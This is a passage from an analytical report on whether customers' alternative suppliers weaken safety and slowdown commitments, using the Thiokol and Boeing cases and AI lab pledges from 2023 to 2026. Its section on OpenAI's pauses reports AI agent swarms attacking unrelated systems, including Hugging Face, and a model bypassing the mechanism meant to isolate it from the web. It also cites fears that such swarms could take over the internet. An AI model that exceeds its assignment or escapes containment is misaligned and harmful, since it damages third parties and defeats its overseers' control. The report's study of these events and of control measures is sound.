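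The threat of a second supplier doesn't explain why Boeing let MCAS depend on a single sensor, when a similar system on its military tanker used two. It also doesn't explain why Boeing withheld information. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not shared this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. In 2016, after Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA had also delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, some of whom knew of problems and did not report them.

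Southwest Airlines had more to do with the secrecy than American did. Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason to play down any new system that might require training. Southwest got this promise even though its alternative was weaker than American's. It had built its business around the 737, so switching to Airbus would have been expensive. But as a very large buyer, it had other kinds of bargaining strength.

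### The five links in each case

The two cases support the five links of the claim very unevenly.

| Link | Thiokol, January 1986 | Boeing, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs the customer | Documented: NASA wanted 24 flights a year | Documented: American wanted to replace an ageing, fuel-hungry fleet |
| The customer has an alternative in time | Missing for the launch; planned for later purchases | Documented: the A320neo was on sale |
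| Using it would pay | Inferred: NASA saw strategic benefits but no clear savings | Documented: American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft |
| The supplier foresees this | Documented for the company; missing for the managers that night | Documented: Arpey phoned McNerney |
| The supplier gives way because of it | Reversal documented; this cause inferred | Change of plan documented; American's share in it partly inferred |

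Boeing's choice of a quicker design nearly fits the full chain from a customer's alternative supplier to a weakened safety commitment, but Boeing had made no such commitment. The last link is missing for the decisions about MCAS. Thiokol's case includes a safety dispute, unlike Boeing's, but NASA had no other motor to use for the launch.

Boeing was planning for the rest of the decade, and its customer could sign with a competitor that summer, whereas Thiokol was deciding about a launch the next morning, when its customer's alternative was still years away. An AI lab's partner that could sign with a second lab would therefore have more influence when the first lab plans its next model than in a last-minute dispute over a release, unless the partner had a replacement ready to use.

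### The cases nobody investigates

Without the accidents, which killed hundreds of people, there would have been no sworn testimony about Lund's hats and no congressional search through Boeing's emails, and neither decision would be known in such detail. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often a second supplier causes anyone to give way.

Suppose 100 suppliers each have a customer who could buy elsewhere, and another 100 do not. In each group, 20 suppliers make a concession on safety, and one of those concessions ends in disaster. The threat of losing the customer has made no difference. Yet investigators of the disaster in the first group would find a worried supplier, an impatient customer and a concession, and could easily conclude that the worry and impatience caused the concession. To see the mistake, they would have to look at the other 198 suppliers, which nobody has investigated.

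The shuttle programme's own record is a partial check on whether the threat of a second supplier mattered. NASA's search for a second source was active again from early 1984, so more than a dozen shuttles flew while Thiokol faced a possible rival. Large customers often look for second suppliers, so finding such a search shortly before an accident is weak evidence that it played a part. NASA also accepted delays in the same period, and called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of crosswinds. If Thiokol had held to its recommendation that night, the launch would have been delayed again, and few people outside the programme would have heard of the argument.

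Selecting cases that ended in disaster can also hide evidence for the claim. If a supplier shortens its tests to keep a customer and no accident follows, there is no inquiry to record the decision. A sample of disasters therefore exaggerates how often giving in ends badly, but it could either exaggerate or understate how often suppliers give in. The studies of inspectors and auditors avoid much of this problem because they also count uneventful decisions. A comparable study of engineering would have to start from a full list of disputed launches or aircraft programmes, including those in which the supplier made its customer wait.

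## How pledges to slow down fared from 2023 to 2026

AI labs have made only a handful of well-known promises about speed, so each one can be followed to its outcome, including those that led to no accident or inquiry. A partner's alternative has a documented role in an outcome only if someone at the lab or the partner linked the two, in public or in a message that later became public. Having an alternative at the time isn't enough, because by 2026 nearly every large partner had one, whether or not the lab kept its promise.

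### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, a year before its first deal with Microsoft. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

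Few promises would require more of a lab than OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that shares its values and is close to building AGI. If OpenAI kept it, a partner waiting for its next model would have to look elsewhere. But OpenAI decides whether a rival meets those conditions. Schelling's point about unclear triggers applies here, because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft would gain by finding that Anthropic or Google met them. OpenAI has never announced that any rival did. Its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, but they did so to find new managers after dismissing Altman.

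In March 2023 an open letter called on all labs to stop training their strongest models for at least six months. No leading lab did so. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own lab, xAI, that July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, still argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. He thinks researchers could therefore have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones.

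### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels and listed the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic's models reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, it would pause the training of stronger models until those safeguards were in place. Tests determined when a model had reached a new level, which made the trigger clearer than the one in OpenAI's charter, but Anthropic wrote and ran the tests itself.

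The promise did not deter Amazon, which announced six days later that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Amazon may have thought a pause was unlikely, or wanted a careful supplier for its business customers.

Anthropic never announced a pause under this policy. By February 2025, a pause would have hurt the company, which was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hurrying to keep up with its competitors' launches, and closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. In May 2025, it could not rule out that its next major model, Claude Opus 4, needed the stricter safeguards of the third level. It had those safeguards ready, so it released the model with them. The policy worked as intended then, but it never forced Anthropic to choose between a long delay and its partners.

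From October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Similarly, the players in Tan's model gain no safety by waiting when they expect a rival to go ahead anyway.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if competitors didn't. Under the new version, it would delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk and separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited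 governments' slowness to regulate and the fact that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold.

These reasons concern rivals, governments and the science of testing, but not Amazon or Google, which had both invested in Anthropic and had their own models.

The new condition is still what we would expect from a lab worried about its partners. When a lab is clearly ahead, its rivals can't catch up during a short delay, and its partner can't buy an equally good model elsewhere. A lab that is level with others has neither protection. Anthropic's rule therefore calls for a delay when pressure from both rivals and partners is weak, and not when both are strong, so we can't tell from its wording which pressure the company's leaders had in mind. The only direct evidence is Kaplan's explanation, in which he blamed competitors.

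### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's pauses in 2026, which it had not promised in advance, were the first that a leading lab announced after the industry began seriously discussing a slowdown. That summer, a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

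On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When OpenAI resumed, it trained frontier models without a live internet connection and had installed a central system that could halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

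During the second pause, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The next day, Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

Microsoft had better alternatives to OpenAI during these pauses than at any earlier time. Since October 2025 it had been free to build AGI alone, and it was already buying models from Anthropic. OpenAI paused anyway, and neither company has publicly described any objection from Microsoft. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim, in which any good alternative for a partner makes a lab afraid to wait.

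The pauses put little strain on the relationship, though. Eleven days without training is about 6 percent of a six-month delay, and OpenAI's existing products stayed on sale throughout. On 29 September, in the middle of the second pause, the company held its annual developer conference and presented new products, including a personal assistant, as Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A cloud company that sells OpenAI's models would hardly have noticed the pause, and would be affected later only if the next model arrived late.

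Investors don't seem to have been alarmed either. Basu cites a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, almost two thirds more than its $852 billion in May. The deal wasn't complete, but OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for that price if its backers were threatening to leave over a pause. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". If he meant it, he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

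Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If commercial pressure affected OpenAI's pace in 2026, it more likely influenced this earlier decision than the pauses. Basu does not connect the executives' reaction to Microsoft.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Kaplan signed, and so did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had resigned over Altman's dismissal in 2023. A partner trying to hire staff away from a lab that had paused would have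 more trouble recruiting people who had signed, although they asked only for the option of a common slowdown.

On 12 September Amodei called for the slowdown itself. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent the time on alignment.

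His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

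Anthropic committed only to the first step, admitting evaluators. That could make a later promise about speed easier to verify, but a lab can admit evaluators and keep training at full pace. Amodei also specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He expected a coordinated slowdown to leave the labs' commercial advantage intact, which is plausible if rivals all slow down together but less obvious for a lab whose partner has its own models and hasn't joined the slowdown.

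Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, as Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also in favour, so the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Such agreement would matter in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back only if it expects the other to. But an endorsement that doesn't say when or by how much a lab will slow down gives its rivals little to check.

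Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time. They listed the obstacles to a joint slowdown: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Donald Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI had also been heading for share sales that could break records. The list of obstacles did not include a cloud company's threat to buy elsewhere.

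### Fourteen days

In November, Amodei pledged that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this pledge absurdly small. In a scenario he considers, six more generations of Claude lead to critical levels of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

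The calculation is a little unfair to Anthropic, which called the wait an experiment and a first small step. Amodei also wants the wait to lead to a law. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes one that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

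The pledge barely affects a partner. For two weeks, it restricts what Anthropic's researchers may do with a new model, but Anthropic can sell that model to Amazon's or Microsoft's customers from the first day. The nine-month lag in the AI Futures Project's example works the same way but lasts about twenty times as long. A promise of this kind would be a sensible first step for a lab that feared its partner's reaction, but also for one that had never thought about its partner and worried only about falling behind OpenAI. In both cases, the lab's later models would arrive slightly late.

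Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the pledge. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead commercially so that others copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top", but he admits that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safety standards he considers far too low.

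Amodei's best evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Researchers who could work anywhere helped to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023, but if Amodei is right, their outside options can also work in favour of safety, because they can punish a careless lab by going elsewhere. His evidence is his own impression, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates have a reason to tell Anthropic what it likes to hear.

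### How partners and the president answered

The companies that sell to the labs were less enthusiastic about slowing down than the labs were. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI. Both stressed that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Shares in chip companies fell after the labs' statements. Investors had a reason to sell, since labs that train more slowly may buy fewer chips.

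Nvidia was a partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had no other labs to turn to if the whole industry slowed down. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opposition to a slowdown is therefore poor evidence that a partner's ability to leave weakens a lab's commitment to slow down.

Microsoft did have alternatives. But Suleyman, who runs its AI division, had told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to run away from human control. Like the labs' pledges, this partner's promise to slow down was conditional, and its trigger was at least as vague as theirs.

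Trump objected openly, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he invited the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House, and that morning he promised to "never stifle the growth of a technology" he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. He described AI as a contest with China that had no second place.

### The White House accord

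The lunch produced a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" but describes the same text and signatures.

Besides Trump, six people signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, lists the same six companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

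The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks those controls and has faults corrected
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The accord doesn't limit speed. A company could double the pace of its research and still comply in full, as long as its controls and auditors kept working. Stan notes that the accord also has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", but in Schelling's terms it doesn't bind, because a company that ignores it forfeits nothing it has staked. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Deutscher observes that the six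 companies had already put several of the measures in place.

The document on audits followed seventeen days after the labs endorsed a slower pace, and Stan's account helps explain its focus. According to Semafor and Politico, Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. He wrote and circulated the draft, and Huang helped gather support. The two executives who had played down the danger therefore shaped the industry's response to it. Amodei signed the document, but according to Basu, he told reporters that it was only "a start" and that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

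The accord would not have limited Microsoft's or Amazon's commercial freedom, so their absence means little by itself. It would matter more if the six signatories ever used their regular meetings to agree on a pace, because two of the largest partners would then be outside the agreement. Gan's common rule, by contrast, covers every developer.

### The Pentagon finds other suppliers

The clearest case of a customer using its alternatives against a lab's commitment concerns military use of AI. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

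Amodei refused. When the deadline passed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said its contract contained similar protections.

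Most of what the claim predicts happened. The customer disliked the restriction, had other suppliers, warned the lab that it would use them, and then did. Only the last step, in which the lab gives way, did not happen.

The contract's size helps explain why. The two-year contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's sales, which were running at about $14 billion a year. In the formula from the start of this report, *p* was close to 1 but *L* was small, while Anthropic had much to lose with its staff and other customers if it dropped limits it had defended in public. Anthropic would lose far more if Amazon or Google left than if the Pentagon did.

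Hegseth then tried to increase the pressure by announcing that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have forced Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia to choose between the military and Anthropic. The formal designation in March was narrower. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence, and Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told the court that the government's actions could still cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

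An ordinary customer with alternatives can only leave, but a government can also try to keep others away. Anthropic therefore resisted more pressure here than a company faces in the usual bargaining model. The three cloud companies also had other models to sell, but they were making money from Claude and didn't use the dispute as a reason to drop it.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. In late March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law, so the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts while that case continued. Despite the dispute, Amodei and Trump signed the same accord at the White House in September.

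Anthropic published its revised scaling policy in the same week as the refusal, and on the day Hegseth met Amodei. Despite the timing, CNN reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the revision was unrelated to the dispute with the Pentagon. The department's demands are consistent with that report, since it wanted different rules on use and had not asked Anthropic to train models faster.

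A promise to limit how AI is used is also easier to keep than a promise to slow down. Anthropic could refuse two uses and keep selling everything else to its other customers, and the refusal did not let any rival overtake it in research. A long delay, by contrast, would affect every customer at once.

### Whom the labs blamed

| Decision | Reason the lab gave | Documented part of a partner's alternative |
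|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause, never invoked | None | None |
| Anthropic drops its unilateral pause, February 2026 | Rivals, weak regulation, uncertain tests | None |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Two uses it would not allow | The customer turned to other suppliers, and the lab held firm |
| OpenAI's pauses, August to October 2026 | Failures to contain its own models | None |
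| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | A first step towards a speed limit | None |

No lab has publicly blamed a partner for weakening a promise to slow down. Anthropic blamed pressure from rivals for the one clear retreat from such a promise, and the 1,171 employees described the same pressure.

These explanations should be discounted somewhat. A lab loses nothing by complaining about rivals, and the complaint supports its case for regulation. If it announced that Amazon or Microsoft had made it hurry, it would insult a company that supplies its computing power and suggest to other customers that its safety promises were negotiable. Labs would therefore give much the same explanation whether or not their partners had influenced them. Private messages would be better evidence, but those reported from the OpenAI trial mention no such dispute, and Anthropic's dealings with Amazon and Google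 have not been made public to a comparable degree.

The order of events helps somewhat where the explanations don't. When Anthropic adopted its strict policy in 2023, Google was developing its own leading models and Amazon was about to open a service that sold models from several labs. Anthropic therefore made its strongest promise when its partners could already go elsewhere, and dropped it more than two years later. The partners' alternatives improved in between, but so did Anthropic's rivals, often because the alternatives and the rivals were the same companies.

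OpenAI's history is the opposite of what the claim predicts. OpenAI announced no pause in training while its contract barred Microsoft from building AGI, but it announced two within a year of lifting the ban. The most likely reason is that its models had started breaking into other people's computers, which would have given it grounds to pause under either contract.

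## Ways to make a commitment survive a partner's alternatives

In the worked example, the lab waited 10 months when its partner's outside option was worth 30 and only 5 months when it was worth 50. A remedy could make the partner's outside option worth less, reduce what the lab loses if the partner leaves, or give the decision to people who don't bear that loss. No remedy has yet held a lab to a long delay, so the evidence comes from models, related law and a few partial attempts.

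### A rule for whoever trains the model

Suppose a law limits how soon anyone may start a training run above a certain size. Under this law, Microsoft could still have hired OpenAI's staff in 2023, but its new subsidiary would have had to wait as long as OpenAI. Building in house or buying from a second lab would be no faster. The second link of the claim then fails, because the partner has people and chips but no way to get a stronger model sooner. If the law cut the value of the partner's option from 50 to 30, the lab in the example would go back to waiting 10 months.

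The law would have to cover the training run, whoever carries it out. If it named particular companies, a partner could move the work to a new company. It should also cover further training of a licensed model and models that a company uses only internally.

The best objection to national rules is that companies can move the work abroad. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules could lead countries to compete for them by offering lenient terms. A cloud company with huge data centres in one country can't move as easily, though it can rent data centres elsewhere. In the United States, Trump's promise never to stifle AI is a more immediate obstacle.

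The companies could agree on a pace among themselves sooner than Congress could pass a law, but competition law is an obstacle. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI six days after Amodei's September essay. They argue that the labs illegally agreed to slow down, which made paid subscriptions worth less. Several executives endorsing an essay may not amount to an agreement. Amodei had anticipated the problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks among the companies "or at least enable" them.

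The plaintiffs in an antitrust lawsuit against four AI companies don't object to a lab slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If the plaintiffs won, a lab could still make a promise alone or lobby for a law, but it couldn't privately agree with other companies to slow down. A lab's contract with a partner that builds its own models might count as such an agreement.

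### What a contract with the partner can forbid

A contract could suspend the partner's licence during a safety pause. But if this also stopped the partner from selling the lab's existing models, the pause would cost it more, which would strengthen the first link. The lab would do better to suspend only the partner's rights to train successors from the lab's models and to see the lab's new research. Those rights could give the partner an alternative to relying on the lab, while income from existing models doesn't shorten the delay.

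A partner would reasonably fear that the lab might declare a safety pause just to get better terms, so someone else has to confirm that the pause is genuine. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose supervisors inside each lab, paid from a common fund, who could stop certain training runs and releases. Only an independent body could extend an emergency stop, and the lab would have a fast right of appeal. The same decision could trigger a licence clause. A lab facing a stop over years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad, as Rosenbacke and colleagues concede, and so could a partner.

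The contract could also bar the partner from building a rival model for a time. Microsoft accepted such a ban until October 2025, but OpenAI never paused for long while it was in force, and gave it up when it needed Microsoft's approval for its conversion. The people who made the arrangement could cancel it, as with the bet in Schelling's house sale. A lab could make cancellation harder by requiring the consent of a third party with no stake in either company.

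California law is more lenient toward a contract that bars a partner from building its own AI than toward one that bars it from hiring the lab's staff. The state prohibits clauses that keep employees from joining a competitor, and since 2024 it has applied that rule no matter where the employee signed. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that courts should judge restraints between businesses by their effects on competition. A court might therefore uphold a short ban on building that is part of a real partnership.

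A ban on hiring the lab's staff probably would not be enforceable. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeals court refused to enforce a broad clause that charged a customer for hiring its consultant's employees. Federal prosecutors can also treat an agreement between companies not to hire each other's staff as a crime unless it serves a legitimate collaboration. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled employees' claims over such agreements for $415 million.

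The lab could still pay people to stay by promising a bonus at the end of a pause, or shares that vest only for those who remain. Each employee would then wait for more colleagues to leave before following them. This would weaken the third link by making the team more expensive for the partner to absorb. But a rich partner can match the bonus, and in 2023 Microsoft was ready to replace the shares of OpenAI's whole staff.

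### A joint board for releases

Microsoft and OpenAI tried deciding on releases together. In October 2023 Microsoft told the British government that the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability levels at which the board would review a model before its first release or its use in products, and the board had reviewed GPT-4. In principle, such a board prevents the partner from releasing the lab's model while the lab is still testing it, which removes one of the partner's alternatives.

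Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*. Windows Central relays a similar account from The Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, also kept its directors poorly informed about the joint board's work. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He also didn't tell them about the test in India.

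None of these accounts mentions a penalty for Microsoft. It had the model and the servers, so it could go ahead without asking. A stronger version would give each company one of two digital keys, both needed to put a model into service. Requiring both companies to approve a release would also let either insist on more testing, whereas requiring both to approve a delay would let the partner block one the lab wants.

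### A fallback for the lab

A lab can also try to depend less on its partner. It can hold enough cash to get through a dispute and build its own customer base to survive a separation. In the worked example, cash and customers have very different effects on the delay.

Suppose first that the lab has enough cash to outlast its partner in talks, and so gets three quarters of the money. The partner's quarter is at most 25. If its outside option is worth 30, that option now binds even with no delay, so the lab must pay it 30 and keeps 70 − 4*d*. Because the lab bears the full cost of each month of delay, it waits 5 months instead of 10, and its income rises from 30 to 50. If the partner's option is worth 50, it already binds, so the lab's cash has no effect.

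Suppose instead that the lab could earn 40 without the partner, less 2 for each month it waits. If the partner's option is worth 50, the lab can stay, wait 5 months and get a total of 55, counting the value it puts on the delay. Or it can leave, wait 10 months and earn 20. It values that delay at 40, for a total of 60, so it leaves.

| Lab's position | Partner's option worth 30 | Partner's option worth 50 |
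|---|---|---|
| No fallback | Waits 10 months, earns 30 | Waits 5 months, earns 30 |
| Cash to outlast the partner | Waits 5 months, earns 50 | Waits 5 months, earns 30 |
| Business of its own worth 40 | Waits 10 months, earns 30 | Leaves, waits 10 months, earns 20 |

Cash protects the lab's income, but it can shorten the delay, because a lab that gets more of the money also loses more by waiting. A business of its own protects the delay only if it is large enough. Below 35, the lab would stay with its partner and wait 5 months as before. If the two separate, the partner is also free to go ahead without waiting.

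Having several cloud suppliers helps a lab keep its promise if only one of them might leave, but not if all are equally likely to. In the invented example at the start of this report, losing its only partner would cost the lab $20 billion, and the lab broke its promise once it put the chance of that above 5 percent. With four equal partners, losing one would cost $5 billion. If only one might leave, the lab keeps its promise up to a 20 percent chance. If all four are equally likely to leave, the expected loss is the same as with one partner, so the threshold is still 5 percent. Having several suppliers does protect the lab against any one of them switching off its servers.

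*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its first public share sale, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion more from its November share sales. Together, the cash and the share proceeds would cover about four years of spending at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. Shareholders who dislike a pause can sell their shares to someone else, but they can't take this money back from the company.

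But Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If the $800 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $80 billion a year, while its revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $67 billion a year. It could afford a six-month delay but might struggle with one that stopped its growth for years. Being able to afford a delay also doesn't make a lab willing to accept one. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

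### Who can order a pause, and who can undo it

A lab can also address the fifth link, in which it gives way, by giving the decision to people who lose nothing when a partner leaves. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust for decisions of this kind. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who could, for example, give its leaders reason to test models for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize speed to market. The trustees elect and remove directors but don't order a pause themselves. Directors they elect were to make up a majority of the board by late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

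The investors' "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter describe was part of the original design. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls it a failsafe that protects stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises it as an objection, since investors could overrule the trustees, who may have to resist them.

Since the share sale, a company owned by Anthropic's founders has had 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and the shares held by strategic business partners mostly carry none. A cloud company with such nonvoting shares can't vote the trustees out, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. A pause is therefore fairly safe from investors if the founders want it, but not if only the trustees do.

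Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to turn down a rich partner's offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasted this with the sale of Twitter. He told the Associated Press that Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. In the same article, published by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

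OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained these terms before they let OpenAI's 2025 conversion go ahead. OpenAI and a partner therefore can't simply agree to drop them, as OpenAI and Microsoft could with Microsoft's ban on building AGI. However, halting a release doesn't stop the company from training a model or using it internally.

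The best objection to both structures is that OpenAI's directors had full legal control in November 2023 and lost it within days because the staff could leave. Trustees and foundations can't stop employees from leaving either, and partners without votes can still refuse to provide more money. Broadcom supplies Anthropic's computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, and Google has agreed to provide another $10 billion if certain conditions are met, as Zinner describes. Governance probably works best when the staff already support the pause, so that the trustees have to resist only the investors.

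### Promises that wait for the partner

A lab could promise to slow down only once its partner has made the same promise. A partner that signs gives up the option of carrying on alone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises of this kind between two developers. Each can work safely, which costs extra, or unsafely, which is faster by a factor *s*. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*. Developers tend to copy strategies that have earned others more.

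Safety is best for the group, but individuals drift towards unsafe work, when

1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, this range runs from 33 to 78 percent. Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If one then cheats, the other can punish it by slowing it down, but doing so also slows the punisher.

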